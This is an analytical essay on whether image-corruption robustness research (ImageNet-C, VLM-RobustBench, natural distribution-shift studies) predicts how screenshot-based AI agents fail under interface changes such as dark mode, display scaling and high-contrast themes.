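# Does Image-Corruption Robustness Research Predict How Screenshot Agents Fail?

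## What corruption benchmarks measure and how screenshot agents see a screen

Corruption robustness is a computer vision model's ability to keep giving correct answers when image quality falls. Researchers have mostly measured it on photographs. They take a picture of a dog, blur it with a filter, and check whether the model still labels it "dog". A screenshot agent is an AI system that operates software by looking at images of the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The changes it encounters from day to day are of a different kind. For example, when someone turns on dark mode in a settings page, the agent still has to find the switch for notifications. The background is now dark and the letters are pale, but they are as sharp as before.

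Blurring a photo of a dog and switching a settings page to dark mode both change the pixels without changing the right answer. The many existing results on corrupted photos might therefore help predict how screenshot agents fail. This would be useful because a filter runs on any stored image in a fraction of a second, whereas testing dark mode properly requires the live software.

### The ImageNet-C protocol

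In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the pattern that most later work follows. They applied 15 types of corruption, meaning filters that alter the pixels of a finished image, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four are weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression).

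Nearly every corruption on this list is linked to a problem that can occur when taking a photograph. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly, and frost appears when ice crystals form on a lens. Color inversion is not on the list, presumably because no ordinary camera fault produces a negative.

Each type of corruption comes at five strengths, called severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object completely. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions because they wanted to measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

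The score compares a network with a fixed reference. Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$CE^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, scores 100% by construction. The division is there because fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, and without it the harder corruptions would dominate the average.

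A low mCE can come from a network that resists corruption or simply from one that makes few errors to begin with. To separate these, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version, which subtracts the clean error rate from every term:

$$\text{Relative } CE^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

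mCE and relative mCE can differ sharply. ResNet-50, a much stronger classifier than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images but lost slightly more accuracy to the corruption.

Studies of newer models often use simpler measures. The drop is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on changed images, in percentage points. Retention is accuracy on changed images divided by accuracy on clean images. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 20 points and a retention of 75%.

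Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued in *LAION-C* that blur, noise and JPEG artifacts no longer count as unfamiliar input, because the web-scale image collections used to train current models contain many of them. They found close matches for ImageNet-C images in LAION-400M, one such collection, and scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had leveled off across the models they tested. So a model may score well on blur because it was trained on blurred images. The same could hold for dark mode, which is common on the web. If so, the useful question about any change to an image would be how often it appeared in the training data.

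### From a screenshot to a click

A photograph classifier takes an image and returns a label. A screenshot agent has more steps, and several of them can fail.

When an agent running on one of Anthropic's Claude models works on a 1920×1080 display, the program around the model, usually called the harness, captures the screen. Claude models on the standard image tier accept at most 1,568 pixels on a side and 1,568 visual tokens, at one token per patch of 28×28 pixels. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the largest version of this screenshot that fits as 1456×819. For computer use, the harness has to shrink the screenshot because the interface rejects oversized ones (Anthropic's *Computer use tool* includes sample code for this). Shrinking is a form of resampling, in which a program computes a new pixel grid, here with about three quarters as many pixels in each direction. Fine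 strokes in small text lose detail as a result. Padding at the bottom then increases the image's height to 840 pixels, and the image divides into 52 columns and 30 rows of patches, or 1,560 visual tokens.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open-weight vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and produces text) with three parts. A vision encoder turns image patches into lists of numbers, a small network merges each 2×2 block of these into one visual token, and a language model processes the visual tokens together with the words of the instruction. With patches of 16×16 pixels, each token covers 32×32 pixels, so an 896×896 image becomes 784 tokens by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) explains that Qwen models since Qwen2-VL resize the whole image and produce a token count that varies with its size.

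The language model writes a click as text, giving the name of an action and a pair of coordinates. Claude's coordinates are pixel positions in the image it received. If it returns (728, 410) on the 1456×819 image, the harness multiplies both numbers by about 1.319 and clicks at (960, 541) on the real screen. Google's Gemini models return positions on a 1000×1000 grid whatever the screen size, and the harness converts them. Qwen3-VL also uses a scale from 0 to 1000. The Qwen Team switched to this scale after Qwen2.5-VL, partly to make the model more robust to varying resolution and aspect ratio.

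After the click the harness takes a new screenshot and the cycle repeats until the model stops asking for actions.

Harnesses differ a good deal in how much screen detail reaches the model. *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark of agents that edit media, ran Qwen3-VL with a limit of about 13.1 million pixels per screenshot. A 4K screenshot has 8.3 million pixels, so it would stay almost unchanged under that limit, while the standard Claude tier would shrink it heavily. Claude can recover some of the lost detail with a zoom action, which returns a chosen region at full resolution. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* calls shrinking the screenshot before upload the single most effective optimization for click accuracy.

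Anthropic also lists the usual causes of missed clicks. Clicks that always land off in the same direction suggest a scaling mistake in the harness. This can happen on Apple's Retina displays, where the screenshot has twice as many pixels per side as the coordinate system for clicks. Clicks that land close to the target but miss it suggest a very small target, lost detail or a distorted aspect ratio. Changing the display scaling could trigger either problem, and both could be mistaken for the model failing to cope with the new setting. Only the loss of detail resembles anything in ImageNet-C, and research on blurred photographs would not have predicted the scaling mistake, which is an arithmetic bug.

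Some agents do not depend on pixels alone. Browsers and operating systems keep an accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on screen that exists mainly for screen readers. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, one line of the tree contains the word "button", the label "Search" and a reference number, which the model can use to click the button without giving coordinates. Dark mode does not change this line, and the reference still works when the layout shifts. Playwright's *Snapshots* describes a browser tool that uses the tree instead of screenshots. OpenAI offers both a screenshot toolset and one that returns page text, and for GPT-6 Astra it recommends another method, in which the model writes code to operate the interface.

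However, the tree often has no useful entries for interfaces drawn on a canvas, remote desktops and some embedded frames, so a browser agent falls back on screenshots there. Anthropic's desktop tool works "through screenshots and coordinates alone". Evidence about images bears most directly on what an agent does in these cases.

### Grounding and the hit criterion

Grounding is the step of finding the screen position of the element that an instruction refers to. Researchers usually test it in isolation, with one screenshot and one instruction. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, use the common scoring rule. If the correct element occupies a box with corner $(x, y)$, width $w$ and height $h$, a predicted point $(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$ is a hit when

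$$x \le \hat{x} \le x + w \quad \text{and} \quad y \le \hat{y} \le y + h.$$

Anything else is a miss, whether by one pixel or by half the screen.

The label "dog" is correct wherever the dog stands in an image, but in grounding the correct answer is a location. When a new setting moves the button, testers have to locate its box again before scoring. The size of the box also affects the score, because a small error in position can miss a checkbox but still land inside a wide banner.

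Wang and colleagues also report a flip rate, the share of test items whose outcome changes between hit and miss when the image changes. It detects instability that the drop can miss. When they restyled web pages and reordered buttons, 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9%) flipped. Of those, 378 went from hit to miss and 320 from miss to hit, so the drop was only about 1.2 percentage points.

Hendrycks and Dietterich defined flip rate a little differently. In ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of image sequences that change slightly from frame to frame, they counted how often the predicted label changed and divided by AlexNet's figure. Their flip rates therefore can't be compared numerically with those of Wang and colleagues, though the idea is the same.

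### Corruption and re-rendering

A corruption computes new pixels from those of a finished image, whereas in a re-rendering the software redraws the screen under a new setting. Wang and colleagues deliberately used re-rendering in their test, with changes to the page "rather than pixel-level transforms". Their pipeline opens a saved web page in a real browser and injects a new stylesheet or changes the zoom level or font size. After the browser redraws the page, the pipeline finds the target's new bounding box and then takes the screenshot.

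When a browser re-renders a screen, it redraws every letter from its outline, so the text stays sharp, but elements may move, lines may wrap, and a menu may collapse. Most image corruptions degrade the letters but leave the layout unchanged. Even so, each familiar corruption has an interface setting that most resembles it.

| Corruption | Nearest interface setting | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
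| Color inversion | Dark mode | Inversion turns photographs and logos into negatives; a dark theme has its own palette and usually leaves pictures alone |
| Contrast change | High-contrast theme | Robustness tests mostly lower contrast; the theme raises it and may replace colors outright |
| Downsampling | Display scaling | Downsampling discards detail; scaling redraws the letters at a new size and can shift the layout |

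Inversion and dark mode look like the closest match. Both are photometric changes, which alter color, brightness or contrast and leave every element in place, as long as the dark theme keeps the layout, which most do. Downsampling and display scaling are the loosest match, because downsampling makes text smaller and the scaling setting most people choose makes it larger.

However, screenshot agents do encounter true corruptions, which come from their own harness. Shrinking a large screenshot to fit a model's limits is downsampling in the strict sense. Anthropic accepts screenshots as JPEG or PNG and suggests compressing large ones, which can add the compression artifacts that ImageNet-C imitates. Changing a single setting can therefore cause the operating system to redraw the screen at a new scale and the harness to then resample the screenshot.

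### Four meanings of "predict"

Corruption research could predict at least four different things about agent failures, and evidence that it predicts one may not show that it predicts the others.

The most demanding prediction is the size of the loss. If inverting the colors of a screenshot lowers a model's score by 10 points, dark mode should also lower it by about 10. This is hard to test because blur comes in five strengths, while dark mode is either on or off. Someone has to choose which strength to compare with dark mode, and almost any drop will match one of them.

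A weaker claim concerns which changes hurt most, for instance that losing resolution does more harm than changing colors. The mCE tables are poorly suited to this question because they divide a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass, but the division has removed the differences in difficulty between corruptions that the comparison needs. A reader needs raw error rates or drops in accuracy instead.

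Someone choosing between two models for an agent could tolerate inaccurate scores from a corruption benchmark as long as it ranked the models correctly. Results on photographs give some reason to doubt that the ranking would hold for screenshots. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that VGG networks, an older family, did worse than ResNets on corrupted images but could be as stable or more so on the gradually changing sequences of ImageNet-P. If the ranking can change between two tests on the same photographs, it could well change between photographs and settings pages.

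Finally, the research might predict which remedies help agents, such as training on damaged images or changing the architecture, even where the losses measured on benchmarks do not match those of agents. The early results on remedies were also mixed. Multigrid networks, which process an image at several scales at once, lowered the mCE to 73.3% from ResNet-50's 76.7% but gave no noticeable benefit on ImageNet-P. Earlier work that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite found that training on one type of blur was not enough to protect a network against other blurs.

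## The case that corruption findings carry over to screenshots

Findings about corrupted photos may carry over to screenshots mainly because a vision-language model puts both through the same resizing step and vision encoder. Shrinking may erase thin strokes, and reversed colors may shift the encoder's output away from the patterns the language model learned to interpret. This damage would occur before the language model combines the image with the instruction, and an agent that works from screenshots alone has no other information about the screen.

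Agents often start from the same trained weights as general-purpose models, too. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested three grounding models built on general-purpose Qwen models: SeeClick, from Qwen-VL, and OS-Atlas-Base-7B and UGround-V1-7B, both from Qwen2-VL. *CutVerse* ran Qwen3-VL itself as an agent, and the corruption tests described below also include the Qwen3-VL family.

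A screenshot agent that shares parts with an image model may not share its weakness to corrupted images, because further training on screenshots may have removed that weakness. But a developer who trains on undamaged screenshots has no particular reason to expect this.

### Interface changes as noise

Researchers who test agents already use terms from corruption research. Zhao and colleagues treat different operating systems, themes, resolutions and renderers as sources of "natural noise", which they say blurs boundaries and shifts colors. They imitate it with Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, color jitter and contrast adjustments, and they also limit how many pixels the model receives. They left out lighting changes, perspective transformations and random rotations because screenshots don't come from a camera. The same reasoning could exclude Gaussian noise, which in photographs comes largely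 from the sensor. Their design assumes that filters can imitate differences such as a change of theme, so it can't by itself show that they do.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, carried the idea of "common corruptions" over to whole computer tasks. They define an agent's corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{C_i \in \mathcal{C},\,(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{R}\big(s_T = y \mid x, (C_i(\mathcal{S}), C_i(\mathcal{O}), \mathcal{A}, C_i(\mathcal{T}))\big)\right]$$

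Here $x$ is a task, $y$ its goal, $s_T$ the final state of the computer and $\mathcal{R}$ a score between 0 and 1. A corruption $C_i$ may alter the computer's states $\mathcal{S}$, the agent's observations $\mathcal{O}$, and how the computer responds to actions $\mathcal{T}$, but it leaves the available actions $\mathcal{A}$ unchanged. An ImageNet-C filter would be the special case that alters only the observations.

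In practice, most of their corruptions do not resemble filters. They applied nine types to the 369 desktop tasks of OSWorld, a standard agent benchmark, producing 3,321 corrupted tasks. The nine include pop-ups, accidental clicks, minimized windows and a lost network connection. Only a change of screen resolution has a clear counterpart in ImageNet-C. The usage is still spreading, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, count even a larger font on a phone as "noise". This work shows that agent researchers find the old question useful, but measurements on current models are needed to show whether the old answers hold.

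### What VLM-RobustBench tested

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) covers 49 changes to images. Forty-two of them come at three severities (low, mid and high), and the other seven, which include color inversion, grayscale and flips, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The benchmark adds geometric distortions, blocked-out areas, ten changes of color and tone, resizing, and overlays such as watermarks to the familiar blurs, noises and weather effects.

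*VLM-RobustBench* tested 11 open-weight models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The averages below cover nine of them and exclude the two "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which reason at length before answering. A later version of the paper, for the machine learning conference ICML, extends the test to 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reaches the same main conclusions.

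All the questions are multiple choice. The 869 from MMBench mostly concern what is visible in a picture, whereas the 532 from MMMU-Pro ask for specialist knowledge and reasoning as well. A model can get some of these right without seeing the picture, by guessing or from general knowledge. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran every model with the image removed and defined its visual gain as

$$VG = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\varnothing}$$

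where $\text{Acc}_{\varnothing}$ is accuracy without an image. The relative corruption error of change $k$ at severity $s$ is the drop as a share of that gain:

$$RCE_{k,s} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{k,s}}{VG} \times 100\%$$

At 100%, the change has removed everything the picture contributed, and above 100% the model would do better with no picture. Visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a five-point drop removes a much larger share of that gain on MMMU-Pro.

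### Which changes cost the most

At low severity, MMBench scores fell by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and image change. The large losses came from a small number of these combinations.

Darkening images to a tenth of their brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average. Glass blur, which scrambles pixels over short distances, lowered them by 8.1 points at its lowest severity. The darkening figure is a bit uncertain, since the appendix reports a loss of 3.99 points for the Qwen models alone, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.6. Low-severity glass blur lowered those same models' scores by 6.96 points, so it did more harm than darkening whichever figure is right.

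Saxena and colleagues conclude that the visible severity of a change is a weak predictor of how hard it is for a model.

Glass blur is a weaker example of this than it looks, because its losses shrink as severity rises (from 9.8 to 7.1 points for the InternVL models). Its only listed parameter is the width of the blur, so a higher setting may smooth over the scrambled pixels. Within one type of change, severity predicts the drop fairly well on MMBench, where the rank correlation between them averages 0.71 (on MMMU-Pro it is 0.34). It predicts poorly mainly when comparing different types. For instance, JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 0.3 points.

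The largest losses, 26 to 34 points on MMBench, came from "upsample" at high severity, which was the worst of the 133 settings for every model. Upsample enlarges the image by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6 and fills in the new pixels by interpolation. Saxena and colleagues do not state whether they then crop the result. Enlarging alone discards nothing, and a model that shrinks the image back to its usual input size should recover something close to the original. Cropping to the original frame would better explain a loss of 30 points, though very large inputs might also cause problems. At a factor of six, cropping would leave only one thirty-sixth of the picture. The loss would then come mostly from missing content, and the 34-point figure would be a poor guide to the effect of any display setting. Even without upsample, spatial changes would cause the largest losses, because elastic distortion,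 which bends the picture unevenly, lowered scores by 23 to 29 points at high severity.

Downsampling is closer to what a harness does to a screenshot. At high severity, a scale of 0.15, it lowered scores by 4.9 points for the Qwen models, 6.7 for Molmo, 8.8 for Gemma and 9.7 for InternVL, with an average drop of about 7.4 across the nine models. The low setting is a scale of 0.75, almost exactly what the standard Claude tier requires for a 1920×1080 display. Downsampling at that scale is not among the five most harmful low-severity changes for any model, so the drop is below three points. A small menu label probably has less detail to spare than most objects in MMBench pictures, so the drop on screens could be larger.

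The published results give no separate figure for contrast, but it is never among a model's five most harmful changes at any severity on either benchmark. Cutting contrast to a tenth therefore lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score by at most 5.7 points. For InternVL3.5-4B, the results only show that the drop was no more than 12.7 points. The claim that contrast matters less than rescaling is therefore an inference from the general pattern for changes of color and tone.

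Color inversion breaks that pattern. It lowered MMBench scores by 10.1 points, about three times as much as removing color altogether (3.2 points), which suggests that swapping light and dark matters more than losing hue. Across the models, inversion and vertical flips each turned roughly 10–15% of all answers from right to wrong.

Inversion lowered scores on MMMU-Pro by only 1.4 points, about a seventh of the drop on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues infer that perception depends on absolute color relationships and reasoning does not. But much of the gap arises because MMMU-Pro depends so little on pictures. Dividing each drop by the benchmark's average visual gain gives a loss of about 22% on MMBench and 12% on MMMU-Pro, which is less than a twofold difference.

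They suggest that the overall pattern arises because encoders learn what patches normally look like. Distortion and resampling rearrange the contents of patches, whereas darkening or compression leaves local structure intact. They did not test this hypothesis, and inversion fits it badly because it keeps every edge in place.

Model families differed in ways that size does not explain. The smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models each lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy in 3.8% of settings, compared with 9.8% for InternVL3.5-4B. But rankings varied by benchmark. By mean corruption error, InternVL3.5-14B ranked seventh of nine on MMBench and first on MMMU-Pro.

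### Where in the model the effect disappears

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked inside several vision-language models and found a less reassuring explanation than robust vision for why many corruptions barely change a model's answers. They agree that these models cope with many common corruptions, so they chose seven that cause more trouble: four kinds of noise, two blurs and snow.

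They applied these to photographs from Pascal VOC, an object recognition dataset, and measured accuracy at three stages. For the vision encoder and the projection (the small network that passes the encoder's output to the language model), they trained a simple classifier on the frozen output and checked whether it could still identify the object. For the last stage, they scored the model's written answer.

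| Model | Drop at encoder | Drop at projection | Drop in written answer | Clean accuracy of written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NEXT | 7.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 94.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 90.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 70.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 | 38.0% |

The written answers look the most robust, but Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to information that the language model fails to use even on clean images. BLIP-2 names the object correctly only 38% of the time, so it has little accuracy to lose when the encoder's output gets worse. In LLaVA-NEXT, the strongest of the four models, almost all of the loss from the encoder also appears in the written answers.

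These are older models, and four are too few to establish a trend. Still, the thinking models in VLM-RobustBench show something similar. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on clean MMMU-Pro images when answering directly, and its worst drop was 9 points. The thinking version scored 50.0%, with a worst drop of 23.1 points. A model that makes better use of the picture can apparently lose more accuracy when the picture degrades, and a screenshot agent relies on the picture for nearly everything.

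### Questions that need no exact location

One objection is that none of these tests requires a model to point at anything. A model can answer "dog" from a blurry shape, but a click has to land inside a box that may be only a few pixels wide.

Defenders can reply that photo results therefore underestimate how much corruption harms screenshot agents. An agent has to recognize the "Save" button before it can click it, so anything that harms recognition should also harm grounding, and the agent can still misjudge the button's position. Guessing also helps agents less. The nine models answered about 41% of MMBench questions correctly without any image, while an agent with no screenshot would almost never hit a small button.

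Some evidence on pointing comes from robotics. In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on scenes a robot might face, using multiple-choice questions and grounding tasks. For tasks that asked for a point, they counted a hit if the point fell inside the object's outline, much as in screen grounding. Geometric stress strongly degraded localization, while difficult lighting and materials more often affected recognition. This matches the split between spatial and photometric changes in VLM-RobustBench only loosely, because "geometry" here means hidden, bent, stacked or cluttered objects, not resized images. Zhao and colleagues, who did test grounding on screenshots, found their models notably vulnerable to low resolution.

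Photographs may also be easier for models to handle than screenshots when images are altered. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared how models handle geometric transformations of different kinds of image. Models did best on real photos and much worse on sketches and symbolic scripts, and an unlabeled toolbar icon is arguably closer to a sketch than to a photo. In VLM-RobustBench, scores on questions about structured images with text fell by an average of 4.8 points, one of the five largest drops among MMBench categories.

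### Forecasts for screens

We can use the relative corruption error to roughly convert results on photo questions into results on clicks. Suppose an agent hits 80% of its targets on clean screenshots and would hit almost none without an image, so its visual gain is about 80 points. If each change removes the same share of visual gain as on MMBench, the agent's hit rate would drop as follows.

| Change | Drop on MMBench | Share of visual gain lost | Implied drop in hit rate |
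|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening, high severity | 1.6 | 3% | 3 |
| Downsampling, high severity | 7.4 | 16% | 13 |
| Glass blur, low severity | 8.1 | 17% | 14 |
| Color inversion | 10.1 | 22% | 17 |

The conversion assumes that pointing uses the same visual information as answering questions, which a skeptic would dispute. The order of the rows is a safer forecast than the sizes.

If the corruption findings carry over, rescaling should hurt agents more than contrast changes do. Agents should miss more often when the harness has shrunk a screenshot heavily, as it must for a 4K display on the standard Claude tier, than when the screen uses a high-contrast theme. Agents whose models are derived from Qwen3-VL should also tolerate the shrinking better than agents that use InternVL3.5.

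Inversion should hurt perception in particular. If dark mode affects a model the way inversion does, an agent in dark mode should have more trouble recognizing an icon than working out which menu it needs.

Finally, human judgment is likely to be a poor guide to which screens are risky. A tester might flag a dim, washed-out window that the agent handles well, and pass a slightly distorted one where it misses its target.

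## The case that they do not carry over

A skeptic can accept all of VLM-RobustBench's results and still expect them to predict little about how agents fail. Filters damage a screenshot, whereas a new theme or zoom level produces an undamaged screenshot of a screen that looks different. If an agent misses its target on such a screen, lost detail is usually not the reason.

### Filters and page code

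Given the same pixels, the same strength and the same random noise, a corruption always produces the same result. A re-rendering starts further back, from the page's code $p$ and the display settings $\theta$. If $r$ is the browser's drawing procedure, the screens before and after the change are

$$x = r(p, \theta), \qquad x' = r(p, \theta')$$

Two pages can have different code and still look identical at 100% zoom. At 150%, one may wrap its menu onto a second line while the other collapses it behind an icon. No image filter could produce both outcomes, because its input would be the same pixels each time. The argument is weaker for dark themes, which mostly keep the layout. A filter could approximate them, but it would have to detect photographs and leave them unchanged.

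This is why it matters that GUI-Perturbed, by Wang and colleagues, changes the page's code. It restyles pages to follow design trends such as glassmorphism (translucent panels). To shrink text, it reduces font sizes to 80%, with a minimum of 11 (presumably pixels), and relaxes the page's limits on overflowing text. Downsampling a screenshot to 80% would shrink the buttons, icons and gaps along with the letters, with no minimum size to keep small print readable.

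This realism takes more labor than filtering a screenshot, because a filtered screenshot can reuse the original target box. Wang and colleagues reviewed the test items by hand and kept only the 390 whose target box was correct and whose instruction was unambiguous in all four versions of the page.

The definition of corruption robustness that Hendrycks and Dietterich gave also helps the skeptic. For a classifier $f$ it is

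$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right]$$

where the images $x$ and labels $y$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and each corruption $c$ comes up about as often as it does in the world. They chose corruptions that are frequent in natural images. Frost on a lens never affects a screenshot and dark mode affects a great many, so an average suited to agents would need different changes with different weights.

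### A contrast filter and a high-contrast theme

Web accessibility guidelines measure the contrast between text and background as

$$\frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05}$$

where $L_1$ is the relative luminance of the lighter color and $L_2$ that of the darker one. Relative luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Pixel values are not proportional to the light a screen emits, so for a gray with pixel value $v$ between about 0.04 and 1 the conversion is

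$$L = \left(\frac{v + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}$$

Black text on white has a contrast ratio of 1.05/0.05, or 21:1, the highest possible. Inverting the colors leaves that ratio unchanged and can raise the ratio for other pairs. For example, gray text on white at 4.5:1, the guidelines' usual minimum for body text, becomes a lighter gray on black at about 6:1.

The ImageNet-C contrast filter does something very different. YAMLE, a machine learning library, includes a copy of the published filters, adapted mainly to handle other image sizes. Its code replaces each pixel value $v$ with $(v - m)\,c + m$, where $m$ is the average value across the image and $c$ is a factor that depends on severity. On a page of black text on white with an average value of 0.9, the filter has this effect:

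| Severity | Factor $c$ | Black becomes | White becomes | Contrast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 3.0:1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 2.2:1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.7:1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.3:1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.905 | 1.1:1 |

Even the mildest setting takes black text below the 4.5:1 minimum contrast ratio. White text on a black page with an average pixel value of 0.1 also falls below the minimum, to about 1.4:1 at a factor of 0.1.

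A high-contrast theme raises the contrast ratio. If it replaces a 4.5:1 gray label with a black one, the ratio rises to 21:1. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that contrast in photographs can be high or low, but all five factors in the code are below 1, so the filter only lowers it. A model's losses under this filter therefore can't predict its losses under the theme; if anything, they suggest that the theme should help.

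The skeptic still has to explain why inversion lowered models' MMBench scores by 10 points if it can leave contrast intact. One possible explanation is that most of the drop comes from unnatural colors in pictures. Inverting a photograph turns people's faces blue and daylight skies dark, and a dark theme does neither. But inversion and dark mode both turn dark text on a light background into light text on a dark one, which may also lower scores. The MMBench average combines the two effects, so it can't show which one is responsible.

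### How screenshots differ from photographs

According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, a model that does well on everyday photographs may do much worse on interface screenshots, medical images and charts. Screenshots differ from photographs in several ways, each of which changes what a given filter does.

Most of a settings page is flat color, with thousands of neighboring pixels that have the same value. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each value and clips the result to the valid range. A white pixel can't get brighter, so about half of the random amounts have no effect on a white background, and the rest appear as dark or colored specks. In the mid-tones of a photograph, nearly all the random amounts have an effect, so the same noise setting damages a photograph and a screenshot in different ways.

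Letters consist of thin strokes, often only one or two pixels wide at ordinary text sizes. The lightest defocus blur in the YAMLE code, severity 1, spreads each pixel over a disc with a radius of 3 pixels, which makes neighboring letters run together but leaves a dog 100 pixels wide easy to recognize. The radius does not scale with image size. It is about 1.3% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph, a standard size for classifiers, but only 0.16% of the width of a 1920-pixel screenshot. Severity 1 is therefore not comparable across the two, because the blur is much milder on the screenshot relative to the whole picture but much harsher relative to the objects that matter.

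Targets are also tiny. A 16×16-pixel checkbox covers about 0.01% of a 1920×1080 screen. After the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1456×819 for a standard Claude model, the checkbox is about 12 pixels wide, less than half the width of one 28-pixel patch.

Finally, interfaces repeat the same few shapes. Wang and colleagues give the example of the formula bar in Google Sheets and a browser's search bar, both white rectangles near the top of the screen. Buttons, text fields and links often look alike, so a model has to tell them apart mainly by position. A page may have a dozen identical switches, each with a different label beside it. A good score on blurred photographs is no evidence that a model will match each switch to its label after the page has reflowed.

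Some of these differences support only part of the skeptic's position. Thin strokes and tiny targets are reasons to expect blur and downsampling to hurt agents more than the photo results suggest, and defenders of the corruption findings also believe this. The differences weaken numerical forecasts, such as the 17-point drop implied for inversion, more than they weaken the claim that losing detail is harmful.

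### The dispute over synthetic and natural shifts

Vision researchers have already debated a similar question about photographs alone. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to natural ones. Synthetic changes are edits to existing images, while natural changes come from new sets of unedited images gathered in some other way. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, and the synthetic changes included 38 types of corruption.

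Like the relative mCE, their measure separates robustness from accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve $\beta$ through the 78 models with no special robustness training, which gives the accuracy to expect on the new test from a model's accuracy on the standard one. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_1(f)\right)$$

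They then correlated effective robustness on each natural test set with robustness to image corruptions, across the models outside the baseline group.

| Natural test set | Content | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected to reproduce the ImageNet test set | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Video frames | 0.61 |
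| YTBB-Robust | Frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 |

Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to current synthetic tests is at most weakly predictive of robustness on natural test sets. Training methods meant to improve robustness mostly gave no benefit on the natural sets. Training on far more data helped in some cases, but the largest improvement only cut the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Accuracy on the standard test was a much better predictor. Among models without robustness training, it explained between 83% and nearly 100% of the variation in accuracy on the four natural sets.

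The two video results, with moderate correlations of 0.61 and 0.52, don't fit the conclusion well. Taori and colleagues call them significant and leave them for future work. Video frames often contain motion blur and compression artifacts, so these may be the natural sets that most resemble the filters. ImageNetV2, by contrast, contains no particular visual change, so it is not obvious why resistance to blur should help with it.

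Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, answered an early version of this work. They objected that existing natural test sets vary many things at once, and built new ones that isolate particular changes. One has 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. Another, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A third tests whether models trained on pictures of storefronts in North America can handle pictures of storefronts in France.

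They used these sets to test data augmentation, or training on altered copies of images. AugMix combines simple edits at random, and DeepAugment passes images through a neural network with deliberately distorted weights. Neither uses the ImageNet-C corruptions themselves.

| Test set | Error of ResNet-50 | Lowest error with augmentation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic blurs from ImageNet-C | 65% | 45% | 20 |
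| Real blurry photographs | 58.7% | 51.7% | 7.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9% | 53.2% | 10.7 |
| Storefronts in France | 56.7% | 55.4% | 1.3 |

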